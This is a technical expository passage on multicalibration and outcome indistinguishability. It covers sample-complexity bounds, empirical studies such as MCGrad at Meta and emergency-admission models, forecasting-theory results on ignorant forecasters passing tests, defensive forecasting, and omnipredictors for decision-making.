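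Determining how many cases multicalibration needs took longer. The usual error measure multiplies each group's expected calibration error by the group's share of the population and takes the largest result. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that about 1/ε³ cases are necessary and sufficient for an error of ε, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow with 1/ε. The original algorithm needed 1/ε⁷ under the same error measure. Plain calibration needs only 1/ε², because the learner can estimate the overall rate and predict it for everyone. A fixed number of groups also requires only 1/ε². For example, ten groups divide the population into at most 1,024 cells, and the learner can estimate one rate for each.

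The extra factor of 1/ε comes from having to estimate many probabilities. The lower bound uses about 1/ε kinds of case, with probabilities that rise in small steps. A small number of carefully chosen groups forces any multicalibrated predictor to get these probabilities right to within about ε on average. Estimating each one takes about 1/ε² cases, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³.

The same count works for predictions of several linked quantities. A hospital may want the mean, variance and skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) of patients' length of stay, where each quantity makes sense only once the previous ones are fixed. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that k linked quantities take about 1/ε^(k+2) cases, for any fixed k of at least 2. There are roughly 1/ε^k combinations to tell apart,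 and each takes 1/ε² cases.

The first algorithm to reach the 1/ε³ rate, which converts a method for forecasting one case at a time, has to go through the whole list of groups. It also produces a randomized predictor, so a patient who asks twice may get two different scores. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, credits George Noarov and Aaron Roth with removing the randomness. Okoroafor's algorithm avoids going through the list by using an empirical risk minimization (ERM) oracle, a routine that takes weighted cases and returns the function in the class that fits them best. It uses about d/ε³ cases, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its functions can split in every possible way. A learner who could enumerate the class would need only about 1/ε³ + d/ε². Okoroafor proves that the gap is unavoidable once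 d is at least about 1/ε, as long as d and the number of calls to the routine stay polynomial in 1/ε. For some classes, computing the multicalibration error of a finished predictor is harder than learning a good one.

With constants and logarithms left out, the rates compare like this:

| Goal and method | Cases | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on the whole population | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, best possible rate | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
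| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 1.3 billion |
| Class with d = 400, enumerated | 1/ε³ + d/ε² | 168,000 |
| Class with d = 400, ERM oracle | d/ε³ | 3.2 million |
| Mean, variance and skewness together | 1/ε⁵ | 3.2 million |

Using less data to build the predictor can result in one that takes more computation to run. In Okoroafor's randomized version, a single prediction requires evaluating about 1/ε³ functions from the class, which is 8,000 for ε = 0.05. The simple audit-and-update algorithm for OI applies at most 1/ε² corrections, or 400.

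All these rates assume that the learner sees the real outcome of every case in the sample, but often some outcomes are missing. For example, a hospital may have a file of confirmed diagnoses and a much larger file of untested patients. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to audit a predictor with such data. Suppose 10% of all patients have the disease, and 30% of the confirmed cases fall into one slice of a group. Then the sick patients in this slice make up 3% of all patients. If the untested file shows that the slice contains 12% of all patients, its real rate is 25%, which the hospital can compare with the predictor's score. The method requires knowing the overall rate of the disease, and the confirmed cases must be typical of everyone who has it. In experiments on real data, predictors trained on such incomplete labels were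 often less well calibrated than those trained on complete labels. Corrections based on incomplete labels could improve even predictors trained on complete ones.

### Ordinary training sometimes does the job

A correction after training may be unnecessary, because training also adjusts the model until no available adjustment lowers its average loss on past cases. For example, when a logistic regression has one yes-or-no feature per group, its average score in each group at the best fit equals the group's real rate in the training data, which is multiaccuracy on those groups. A neural network can make far more adjustments, including ones that depend on its own score, so it might end up nearly multicalibrated.

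Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* with more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms. They used five tables of records on subjects like income, credit default and mortgages, each with 10,000 to 200,000 rows, plus two text and two image datasets. For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60. They compared ordinary training with two multicalibration algorithms, the original one and a later one that treats the problem as a game between two players, and with classical recalibration methods like isotonic regression, which fits a single rising curve from old scores to new ones for the whole population.

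The table gives some of their results for a dataset of medical visits. The first figure is the worst group's calibration error on unseen cases, and the figure in brackets is the accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary training | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 (86.6%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.097 (86.3%) |
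| Support vector machine | 0.186 (85.7%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.218 (84.7%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |

The neural network and the logistic regression did not need correcting, and the original algorithm made both worse. The support vector machine and naive Bayes, whose scores are poor probabilities, improved a lot, though for naive Bayes the simple curve did almost as well. The original algorithm gave the same results whichever model it started from, presumably because the setting that did best on the validation data gave the algorithm all the training cases and left none for the model.

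On four of the five tabular datasets, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 for models that were already well calibrated. On the fifth, a dataset of mortgage applications, it reduced that error by 0.03 to 0.07 but lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 2%. This is compatible with Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' proof that post-processing never takes a predictor further from p*, because their theorem compares the predictor before and after the corrections, while Hansen and colleagues also account for the cases held back from training to make them. On the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when they held back 40% of the cases, and accuracy was highest when they held back 10%.

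The results were different for images and text. The original algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six comparisons, from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects tumours in tissue images and from 0.09 to 0.05 for one that classifies product reviews. The review model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. On a dataset of online comments, the algorithm reduced a small language model's error from 0.060 to 0.043 without any loss of accuracy, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. The gains thus did not always come from group-by-group corrections, because some models were miscalibrated for everyone.

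### Millions of records and live systems

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm behind the largest deployment so far, at Meta. The user lists features such as age and country but doesn't have to specify groups. The algorithm fits a sequence of small decision trees to the errors of an existing model, with the model's current score as an extra feature. Because a tree can split on the score as well as on age or country, it can pick out the members of a group whose scores fall in a given range. The corrections change the scores, and therefore which cases fall in each range, so the algorithm repeats the whole fit with the new scores. It stops when the loss on held-out cases no longer falls, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

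On 11 public datasets, Tax and colleagues started from a logistic regression and checked the results on a large set of automatically generated groups. They measured the worst group's calibration error in units of sampling noise. MCGrad reduced this error by 56% on average, compared with 12% for an earlier method that also uses trees, 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original multicalibration algorithm. The original algorithm also lowered the average area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank cases with outcome 1 above the rest, from 0.668 to 0.637. When they checked fewer than 15 groups, the methods were closer, with reductions of 54% for MCGrad, 51% for the earlier tree method, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original algorithm.

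These gains look much larger than those of Hansen and colleagues, whose logistic regressions needed hardly any correction on most tables. Much of the difference probably comes from the data and how miscalibration was measured. Sampling noise shrinks as a dataset grows, so the same miscalibration is larger relative to the noise in a large dataset. The biggest reduction, 93%, came on a dataset with 3.2 million records. The medical visits data, with 11,000 records, had little detectable miscalibration to begin with, and MCGrad reduced it by 3%. Checking thousands of groups instead of a dozen also leaves more errors to find.

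Meta compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, another method that fits a simple curve from old scores to new ones, on 27 models already serving users. MCGrad did better on 24, and Meta switched those models over to it. For one model, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Platt scaling never changes the order of the scores, so a rise like that means the trees learned patterns in the features that the original model had missed. Part of the benefit therefore came from this extra learning rather than from calibration.

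On a second platform, MCGrad lowered the expected calibration error for 86% of 120 models, and in a later round for 86% of 65 models. But for the worst tenth of models in the later round, the error rose by 26% or more. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad cases and attributed most of them to mistakes by engineers, such as using training and test data from different populations.

MCGrad's results also show how loose the theoretical bounds are. For a tolerance of 0.01, the termination proof allows up to 10,000 corrections. On the four datasets where MCGrad ran longest, it stopped after 20 to 35 rounds of at most 94 trees each, or at most 3,290 trees in total. It stopped because further corrections no longer helped on held-out cases, so an audit might still have found errors. Speed was another reason to use trees. In a test with 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per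 prediction and the original algorithm about 5,000.

### Hospitals, language models and very small groups

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, applied multicalibration to models that predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital, using data on 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital in the same city. They compared corrections for broad groups (such as women or Black patients) with corrections for combinations (such as Black women) on each of 100 random splits of the data. At the first hospital, the average calibration error across the combined groups was 0.083 without corrections, 0.074 with corrections for the broad groups and 0.065 with corrections for the combinations. At the children's hospital, the figures were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080.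 The corrected models ranked patients practically as well as before.

Here too, the algorithm should need far fewer corrections than the worst case allows. It corrected slices with more than 0.1% of the visits until each was within 0.01 of its real rate. Each correction lowered the mean squared distance by at least 0.0000001, so there could be up to ten million corrections. But two genders, five ethnic groups and ten score ranges make only a hundred slices, and when the groups don't overlap, a few corrections per slice should be enough.

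The remaining error of 0.065 is more worrying, because it is several times the target of 0.01. Small slices may explain much of it. Half of the visits at the first hospital went into training, so the smallest slices held about 80 visits. With 80 visits and a real rate of 30%, the observed rate is typically off by about 0.05 by chance. At the children's hospital, the smallest slices held only 11. The algorithm can meet its target on such small slices in the training data and still miss it by a wide margin on new patients.

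For language models, the outcome to predict is whether an answer is correct, and the score is the model's confidence in it. The choice of groups is less obvious, because prompts don't have attributes like age or gender. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) introduces several ways to group prompts and versions of the algorithm that work better in practice. It reports that these substantially improved both the error and the calibration of existing confidence scores. In genetics, models predict whether a change in a protein causes disease, and the groups are kinds of change. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* describes a correction for such groups that also made several models better at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

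O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, examined every subgroup defined by combining features in three standard datasets, on income, reoffending and bank marketing. In the income data, most sets of people with identical records have fewer than ten members. Small sets affect minorities more, since 37% of non-white people belong to a set of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. The predictions of a decision tree, a neural network and a multicalibration program called PMCBoost all contradicted the data in a substantial proportion of subgroups. O'Neill and Costello note that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of features, and that multicalibration programs seldom consider more than two or three protected features.

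Their test is stricter than multicalibration in one respect, because it applies to yes-or-no predictions. If exactly half of 100 identical people have outcome 1, a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but predicting "yes" for all of them or "no" for all of them doesn't fit the data. Their classifier makes no prediction in such cases. Sets of three or four people are too small to rule out much either way, so the classifier relies on the larger subgroups those people belong to.

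## Does passing every test show that the predictor is right?

A predictor can pass every test its auditor can search and still be far from the true probabilities p*, either because the tests have too little computing power or because the records contain too little information. When forecasts are made one day at a time, even a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass.

### A lottery with a secret key

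Suppose an online lottery sells numbered tickets, half of which win. The operator's computer determines whether each ticket wins by applying a pseudorandom function to its number and a secret 128-bit key, with no draw. A predictor gives every ticket a 1/2 probability of winning.

The function's outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, so no efficient test written without the key has more than a negligible advantage against this predictor. Seeing thousands of tickets at once doesn't help, and neither does seeing the scores, which are all the same. Yet every score is off by 1/2. The operator, who holds the key, can predict every ticket perfectly and could profit from the errors by choosing which tickets to put forward.

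When Nature is pseudorandom, a small test with the key built in shows that the predictor is wrong. An auditor without the key can't feasibly find that test, so the predictor passes the audit.

The predictor's mean squared error doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 0.25, because a score of 1/2 always misses the outcome by 1/2, and it would also be 0.25 if the operator really tossed a coin for each ticket. As Gopalan and Hu explain, mean squared error is the sum of the predictor's squared distance from p* and the randomness of the outcomes. The distance accounts for all of the 0.25 with the secret key, and the randomness accounts for all of it with real coin tosses, but we can measure only their sum from the data.

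Larger tests help only once they are large enough to break the function. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. If nothing works better than trying them one by one, a test that uses 300 tickets and tries a billion keys has an advantage of about 3 × 10^−30. The advantage stays practically zero until the test can try a sizeable share of the keys, so an auditor cannot tell from years of clean audits how close they are to finding the pattern.

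Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that efficient inspection can miss such errors, and they consider it futile to try to find the true model of Nature from observations alone.

### Information that the records lack

Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have a second job, and 90% of them repay, compared with 50% of the rest. If the lender's records contain nothing that helps predict who has a second job or who repays, a score of 0.7 for everyone passes every test, even tests with unlimited computing power.

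Then the lender adds a question about second jobs to the form. A new test outputs 1 when a borrower has a second job and repays. It does so 45% of the time on real outcomes and 35% of the time on simulated ones. The predictor now fails, although neither the scores nor the borrowers have changed.

In the procedure Dwork and colleagues describe, the lender then collects new cases that include the extra field, adds tests that read it to the class, and resumes the corrections from the old scores. The earlier bound on the number of corrections covers the whole process, however many fields the lender adds, because each correction still brings the scores closer to p*.

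The bound doesn't help the lender decide what to ask, or whether any useful question is left. The predictor passed the audit of the old form, and it would also have passed if each borrower's true chance of repaying had been 70%.

### Forecasters who know nothing

In both examples the predictor at least has the right overall rate, which it could learn from past cases. Forecasting theorists found that a forecaster can pass tests without knowing even that rate.

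Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain every morning and sees the weather that evening, while an opponent who may know her method chooses the weather. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that she can still be calibrated in the long run on every sequence of wet and dry days. She needs no knowledge of meteorology, but she has to pick her forecasts partly at random. An opponent who knew each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and her forecasts would be badly off on both kinds of day.

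Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove a version of this result by treating forecasting as a game. Each day the forecaster picks one of the numbers 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, and Nature picks whether it rains. The forecaster's loss is her calibration error. Suppose Nature must reveal its plan first, including the odds of any coins it will toss but not how they will land. Then the forecaster can calculate the true chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k, and end up nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference in such a game which player has to reveal a randomised plan first. So the forecaster also has a randomised method that does equally well without knowing Nature's plan.

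Calibration over all days is a weak requirement, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also meet stricter ones. Suppose the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet days, and the forecast is always 50%. The forecast is calibrated over all days, over odd days and over even days, but it always rains after two dry days in a row. A checking rule selects days to check, such as those that follow two dry days, based on past weather and possibly on the forecast itself. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that for any list of checking rules, including the infinite list of all rules that a computer program can carry out, there is a method that is calibrated on the days each rule selects, whatever the weather does.

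A forecaster's predictions can come to match the past on every rule in her list without matching the future. Foster and Vohra contrast calibration with merging, a stronger property under which the forecasts eventually agree with the future. She would have merging if she were calibrated on all conceivable rules, but even an infinite list can't contain them all, so the method doesn't extend that far.

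### Every fair exam has a cheat

Calibration may be the wrong test. In general, a pass-fail test takes a record of forecasts and outcomes and passes or fails the forecaster. It seems reasonable to require that the test reach a verdict after a fixed number of days. It also seems reasonable to require that it be fair to experts, meaning that a forecaster who announces Nature's true probabilities passes with probability at least, say, 95%, whatever those probabilities are.

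Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that someone with no knowledge can pass any such test. For every test that meets the two requirements, there is a randomised method that passes with at least the same 95% probability on every sequence of outcomes.

An ignorant forecaster can pass a one-day test by announcing a 50% chance of rain. If the test failed her when it rained, it would also fail an honest expert half the time on days when the true chance is 50%. A test that reliably passes honest experts therefore has to pass her whether it rains or not. Over 20 days, announcing 50% every day no longer guarantees a pass. The test may fail anyone who does this if it rains every day, because an expert who honestly announced 50% each day would almost never see 20 rainy days in a row. The ignorant forecaster has to adapt her forecasts to the weather so far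 and randomise them.

The proof that she can always do this uses the same game as before, with the forecaster winning if she passes the test. If Nature had to reveal its plan, she would announce the true probabilities and pass, because the test is fair to experts. The minimax theorem then gives her a method that works even when she doesn't know the plan. Foster and Vohra explain intuitively that Nature gains nothing by choosing at random among several plans, because that random choice is itself a plan, with probabilities that the forecaster could announce.

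Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this either. The forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of all the tests she might face, and a mixture of fair tests is also fair. Scoring rules such as squared error don't help because, as with the lottery, one can't judge a score without knowing how unpredictable Nature is.

Unlike pass-fail tests, the tests in the definition of OI output 1 or 0 without either being better. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a test compares the average outcomes of two groups. It outputs 0 with a probability equal to the difference between them, and otherwise outputs 1. If 90% of one group repay their loans and 40% of the other do, the test outputs 1 half the time on real outcomes. On outcomes simulated by a predictor that treats the groups alike, it outputs 1 every time. The predictor fails because its simulated outcomes don't match the real ones, even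 though getting 1 every time might look like a better result.

This test can't serve as a fair pass-fail test because it would rarely output 1 for some Natures. A forecaster facing a fair pass-fail test only has to do as well as the Nature that does worst on it, whereas OI compares the predictor with the actual Nature. But translating tests into groups turns any class of OI tests into a list of calibration checks, which p* always passes. So the theorems about ignorant forecasters also bear on OI when outcomes arrive one at a time.

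### What limits on computing change

The minimax theorem doesn't limit how much computation the ignorant forecaster may need. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, showed that limiting the forecaster's computation restores some of the tests' power to detect ignorance.

If a forecaster uses a known deterministic program, a tester can run it and, for each day in turn, write down whichever weather the program gives a probability of at most one half. After ten days, the program has given this sequence a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The test fails a forecaster only if this sequence occurs and she had given it less than, say, a 5% chance. If an expert gives it less than 5%, that probability is correct, so she fails less than 5% of the time. But the program is certain to fail if the sequence occurs. The argument extends to randomised programs. The test takes somewhat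 more computing than the program.

Fortnow and Vohra also found a test that takes little computation but is hard to pass without knowledge. It reads the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by a list of factors. It fails a forecaster only if the factors are correct and she gave them a very low probability after seeing the number. Experts rarely fail, for the same reason as before. An ignorant forecaster who could always pass would have to give the right factors a reasonable probability for every number, so her forecasts could be used to factor large numbers. No known efficient algorithm can do this on an ordinary computer. A more elaborate test requires her to solve even harder problems. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a forecaster passes a test that is vastly simpler than she is.

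*Can theories be tested?* by Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) proves that if Nature is an efficient algorithm, an efficient forecaster with no knowledge can pass any efficient test that is fair to experts. This suggests that the factoring test catches efficient impostors only when Nature is not efficient, for example when it lists factors that no efficient algorithm could find.

Another option is to examine the forecaster's method as well as her record. According to *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), there are tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but they have to use her predictions for histories that never happened, which a tester who sees only her daily forecasts doesn't have.

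### Forecasting by correcting past errors

The minimax proofs show that a method exists but don't give a practical one. Defensive forecasting does, and it is surprisingly simple. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) introduces it with a forecaster whose only goal is for her forecasts to add up to the number of rainy days. She can forecast 0% on the first day, then 100% after each rainy day and 0% after each dry one. Her total is then never off by more than one day, even if wet and dry days alternate and every forecast after the first is completely wrong.

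Vovk, Takemura and Shafer first proposed the general method in 2005 and present it in *Defensive Forecasting* (2018). They add a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. Before each forecast, the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. If the forecaster then chooses p, the sceptic wins S(p) · (y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster chooses that p and the sceptic wins nothing. If S(p) is positive everywhere, the sceptic is betting on rain, so the forecaster announces 100% and the sceptic wins nothing even if it rains. If S(p) is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0%. One of these cases always applies if the stake changes continuously with p, so the sceptic's capital never grows.

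To turn this into a forecasting method, let the past errors set the stakes. Suppose a forecaster has announced 20% on ten days, four of them wet, and 80% on ten other days, five of them wet. Her errors add up to 4 − 2 = 2 on the first ten days and 5 − 8 = −3 on the others. She keeps two running totals of her errors, one that gives more weight to low forecasts and one that gives more weight to high ones:

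- The low total weights each error by 1 − p, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.
- The high total weights each error by p, which gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.

For a new forecast p, the stake is S(p) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 3p. It is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, so there is a zero in between, and she announces 1/3. (With more complicated stakes, a computer finds the zero by repeatedly halving the interval.)

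The squares of the two totals summed to 1² + (−2)² = 5. This sum rises to 5.25 if it rains and to 5.06 if it stays dry. A forecast of 90% followed by a dry day would have raised the sum to 8.7. Because S(p) is zero, the new error neither adds to the old errors nor offsets them, and the sum can't grow by more than 1 a day. After 10,000 days, each total is therefore at most 100 in absolute value, or 0.01 per day on average, even if an opponent chose the weather after seeing each forecast.

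The forecaster doesn't need to randomise here because the weights change gradually with the forecast. If the opponent makes it rain exactly when her forecast is below 50%, her forecasts settle near 50%, sometimes just below it and sometimes just above. She would fail a test that separates 49.99% from 50.01% but, as Vovk and colleagues point out, not a continuous one.

Forecasts made this way aren't necessarily bad. Vovk and colleagues ran their method on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the coin tosses it gave almost the same forecasts as a rule based on the average so far, and when the zeros started, its forecasts moved down fairly quickly. But the guarantee holds whether or not the past resembles the future. Perdomo and Recht describe the probabilities as bookkeeping, and suggest that forecasters might "cleverly cook their books" to look good.

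### Outcome indistinguishability one case at a time

Defensive forecasting carries over to OI with little change, because a test's advantage depends only on the prediction errors, weighted by how much the test's output changes with the outcome. In online OI, the learner sees each case's record and makes a prediction before the real outcome appears. Each test's gap is the sum of its outputs on the real outcomes minus its expected sum on outcomes simulated from the predictions. This gap must grow more slowly than the number of cases T, whatever order the cases come in and however the outcomes are chosen.

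*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the most general version so far. Its algorithm keeps the gap for every test in the class to the order of √T, the size that chance alone would produce even if the outcomes were really drawn from the learner's own predictions. It covers infinite classes of tests and outcomes with many categories or dimensions, whereas earlier methods either handled only yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through a finite list of tests one by one.

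One example is a forecast of rainfall in all 50 US states at once. The algorithm produces a joint distribution for every day. Its means for each state and its correlations between states, such as between storms in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, are right on average. This is true under any weighting of the days that is a linear function of each day's atmospheric measurements. Another example is predicting the next word of a text, with tests that are linear functions of a numerical summary of the words so far. If the summary and the test both have size 1, the average error after a million words is at most 0.004.

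An infinite class can still be narrow, though. The weightings in the worked example above form an infinite class, since the low and high weights can be mixed in any proportions, but the forecaster only had to track two totals. Farina and Perdomo's bound also grows with the size of the weights that a test needs. The key-holder's test for the lottery isn't a small-weight combination of simple features of the ticket number, so the guarantee doesn't usefully cover it.

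### Multicalibration is harder than calibration

These √T guarantees apply to tests with gradual weights. The task is harder if the forecaster has to be right separately for every forecast value she uses, as in the original definition of calibration. The calibration error is then the sum, over all those values, of the gap between the predicted and actual numbers of rainy days. Foster and Vohra's method kept this error to the order of T^(2/3), and nobody did better for more than two decades.

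In 2025 Yuval Dagan and colleagues proved that a rate slightly below $T^{2/3}$ is possible. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, turned their existence proof into an efficient algorithm. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit exponent for the improved rate, about 0.6629.

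For multicalibration no such improvement is possible in general. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that three disjoint groups are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3), which existing methods already reach up to logarithmic factors. In its construction, the forecaster knows the true chance of rain every day, which is always between 25% and 75%. If there are a million days and 100 possible values for that chance, each value comes up on 10,000 days. Even an honest forecaster, who reports the true chance every day, will be off by about 40 rainy days per forecast value because of random variation, or about 4,000 in total.

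A forecaster who only has to be calibrated can cheat to reduce her calibration error. Suppose it has rained too rarely on the days when she announced 50%. She can then announce 50% on a few days when the true chance is 55%, and the extra rain makes up the shortfall. She cannot do this if she must also be calibrated within each of three groups of days, defined by whether her forecast is clearly above the true chance, clearly below it, or close to it. The days on which she cheats fall into the group where every forecast is too low, so the errors add up.

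These groups depend on the forecast. If the number of groups is fixed and they depend only on the record, multicalibration is no harder than calibration, up to a constant factor, because one can run a separate calibrated forecaster for each combination of groups. Multicalibration becomes harder again when the number of such groups grows with T, roughly as (log T)³.

For comparison, smooth calibration uses only tests whose weights change gradually with the forecast. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) established that its best possible rate is √T. The last column of the table omits constants and logarithms.

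| Error | No method can do better than | Best known method | Total over a million days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration | √T | √T | 1,000 |
| Calibration | T^0.544 | T^0.663 | between 1,800 and 9,500 |
| Multicalibration | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The bound for multicalibration penalizes cheating, but it doesn't distinguish an expert from an ignorant forecaster. An honest forecaster who knows every true chance has an error of order T^(2/3). A method that uses no information about those chances matches that error up to logarithmic factors, even against an opponent.

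### Two readings of a model that nobody can refute

Farina and Perdomo find these results encouraging because they think a model that no computation can tell from Nature is effectively the real process. Dwork and colleagues compare an OI predictor to a scientific hypothesis that even the most sceptical scientist can't refute by observation. On this reading, the most we can ask of a model is that observation can't refute it.

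Foster and Vohra are more pessimistic. They regard "theory" as a grander word for "forecast", and they consider Sandroni's theorem evidence against the idea that a theory can be verified on purely empirical grounds. If someone with no knowledge can be sure of passing a test, passing it is not evidence of knowledge.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the ignorant forecaster needs to see each outcome before she makes the next forecast. A predictor fixed in advance can't adjust this way. If it then passes a large class of tests on fresh cases, ignorance is a poor explanation for its success, and its average predictions are very probably right for every group that the tests can pick out. This is evidence about future cases, provided that they come from the same population. Perdomo and Recht stress that this condition is an assumption about the world, which no guarantee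 about past errors can establish.

Even if a predictor passes every test, the evidence covers only what the tests can detect. It can't distinguish a lottery with a secret key from one with real coin tosses, so it doesn't support the claim that a ticket's chance of winning "really is" 1/2. It also doesn't rule out that someone with better records or a larger computer could predict far more accurately.

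Comparing a predictor with a rival forecaster can sometimes show that the predictor isn't right, even if it passes every test. If the lottery's operator published forecasts, their mean squared error would be 0, against 0.25 for the predictor, and a few dozen tickets would be enough to show who knew more. Foster and Vohra report a result by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify which. But Olszewski and Sandroni proved that when none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all still produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify a forecaster who does.

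## Which decisions can safely rest on a multicalibrated predictor?

A good decision, such as whether to treat a patient, doesn't always require the true probability p*. For a wide range of loss functions, acting on the scores of a multicalibrated predictor works about as well as using the best rule from a stated class. This holds as long as the decision doesn't change the outcome and new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

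A loss function assigns a penalty to each combination of action and outcome. Machine learning practitioners normally train a separate model for each loss. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) proposed training a single predictor and using the loss only when someone chooses an action. They call a predictor that supports this an omnipredictor.

### One score, two treatments

One of their examples is a model that estimates whether a patient has a heart condition. A doctor might use it to decide whether to recommend a daily aspirin, or cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart. To put invented numbers on this, take 1,000 patients, of whom 275 have the condition:

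| Symptoms | Patients | Ill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fatigue nor chest pain | 500 | 25 | 0.05 |
| Fatigue only | 300 | 90 | 0.30 |
| Fatigue and chest pain | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |

Suppose that treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one untreated incurs no loss. For aspirin, the loss is 1 for treating a healthy patient and 9 for leaving an ill one untreated. For catheterization, these losses are 6 and 4. For a patient with score v, the average loss is 1 − v with aspirin and 9v without it, so the doctor should give aspirin when v is above 0.1. The average loss is 6(1 − v) with catheterization and 4v without it, so the threshold is 0.6.

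| Rule | Total cost with aspirin | Total cost with catheterization |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 2,475 | 1,100 |
| Treat everyone | 725 | 4,350 |
| Treat patients with fatigue | 475 | 1,600 |
| Treat patients with chest pain | 1,075 | 700 |
| Act on the score | 475 | 700 |

The best simple rule is different for each treatment, and acting on the score matches both. A model trained only for aspirin would have learned to treat everyone with fatigue. That rule lumps together patients with a 30% and an 80% chance of being ill, so it doesn't help the hospital choose patients for catheterization. If the hospital had only the aspirin rule's answers, it could do no better than catheterize nobody, at a cost of 1,100.

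In general, let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from action t when the outcome is y, and let k(v) be the best action if the true probability is v. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class C of rules, with tolerance ε, if for every loss in the family and every rule c in C

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε.

The function k depends on the loss but not on the data, so a user who knows her loss function can compute k without further training.

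### Why acting on the score works

It is not obvious that anything short of p* could have this property, but there is a short proof that uses simulated outcomes. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* introduced it, along with the notion of loss OI. A loss between 0 and 1 can serve as the probability that a test outputs 1, so a user's average loss is something that a test can compare on real and simulated outcomes. The proof has three steps:

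1. If outcomes came from the predictor's own scores, the scores would be the true probabilities. Acting on them would then be optimal, and no rule could do better.
2. The loss of a rule c is about the same on real outcomes as on simulated ones. Otherwise a test that computes this loss would have an advantage.
3. The loss from acting on the score is also about the same on both, for the same reason.

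Acting on the score is nearly optimal on real outcomes as well as simulated ones. If each rule's expected loss differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes, acting on the score has an expected loss at most 2ε higher than that of the best rule in C.

The proof requires only that the relevant losses match, and in the hospital example this takes few tests. A rule's average loss can differ between real and simulated outcomes only if the average score is wrong among the patients the rule treats or among those it doesn't. Multiaccuracy on the groups that rules in C pick out therefore establishes step 2 for any costs. Step 3 needs the average score to be right among patients above and below the user's threshold, and calibration ensures this for every threshold at once. Calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines the two conditions, is thus enough for every bounded loss when rules choose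 between two actions.

With graded actions, such as a dose, the multiaccuracy required depends on the loss. For the losses behind linear and logistic regression, the difference in loss between the two outcomes is proportional to the action, so multiaccuracy on C still suffices. An arbitrary loss may require multiaccuracy on every function of a rule's action, which can be a much larger class.

Gopalan and colleagues' original proof used multicalibration instead. Among patients with the same score, multicalibration makes a rule's actions almost unrelated to who is ill. If the rule gives these patients different doses and the loss is convex, giving them all the average dose does not increase the expected loss, and the best single dose is the one chosen from their score. The proof covers all convex losses that change gradually with the action. For non-convex losses, Gopalan and colleagues showed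 that a predictor can be multicalibrated on C without being an omnipredictor for C.

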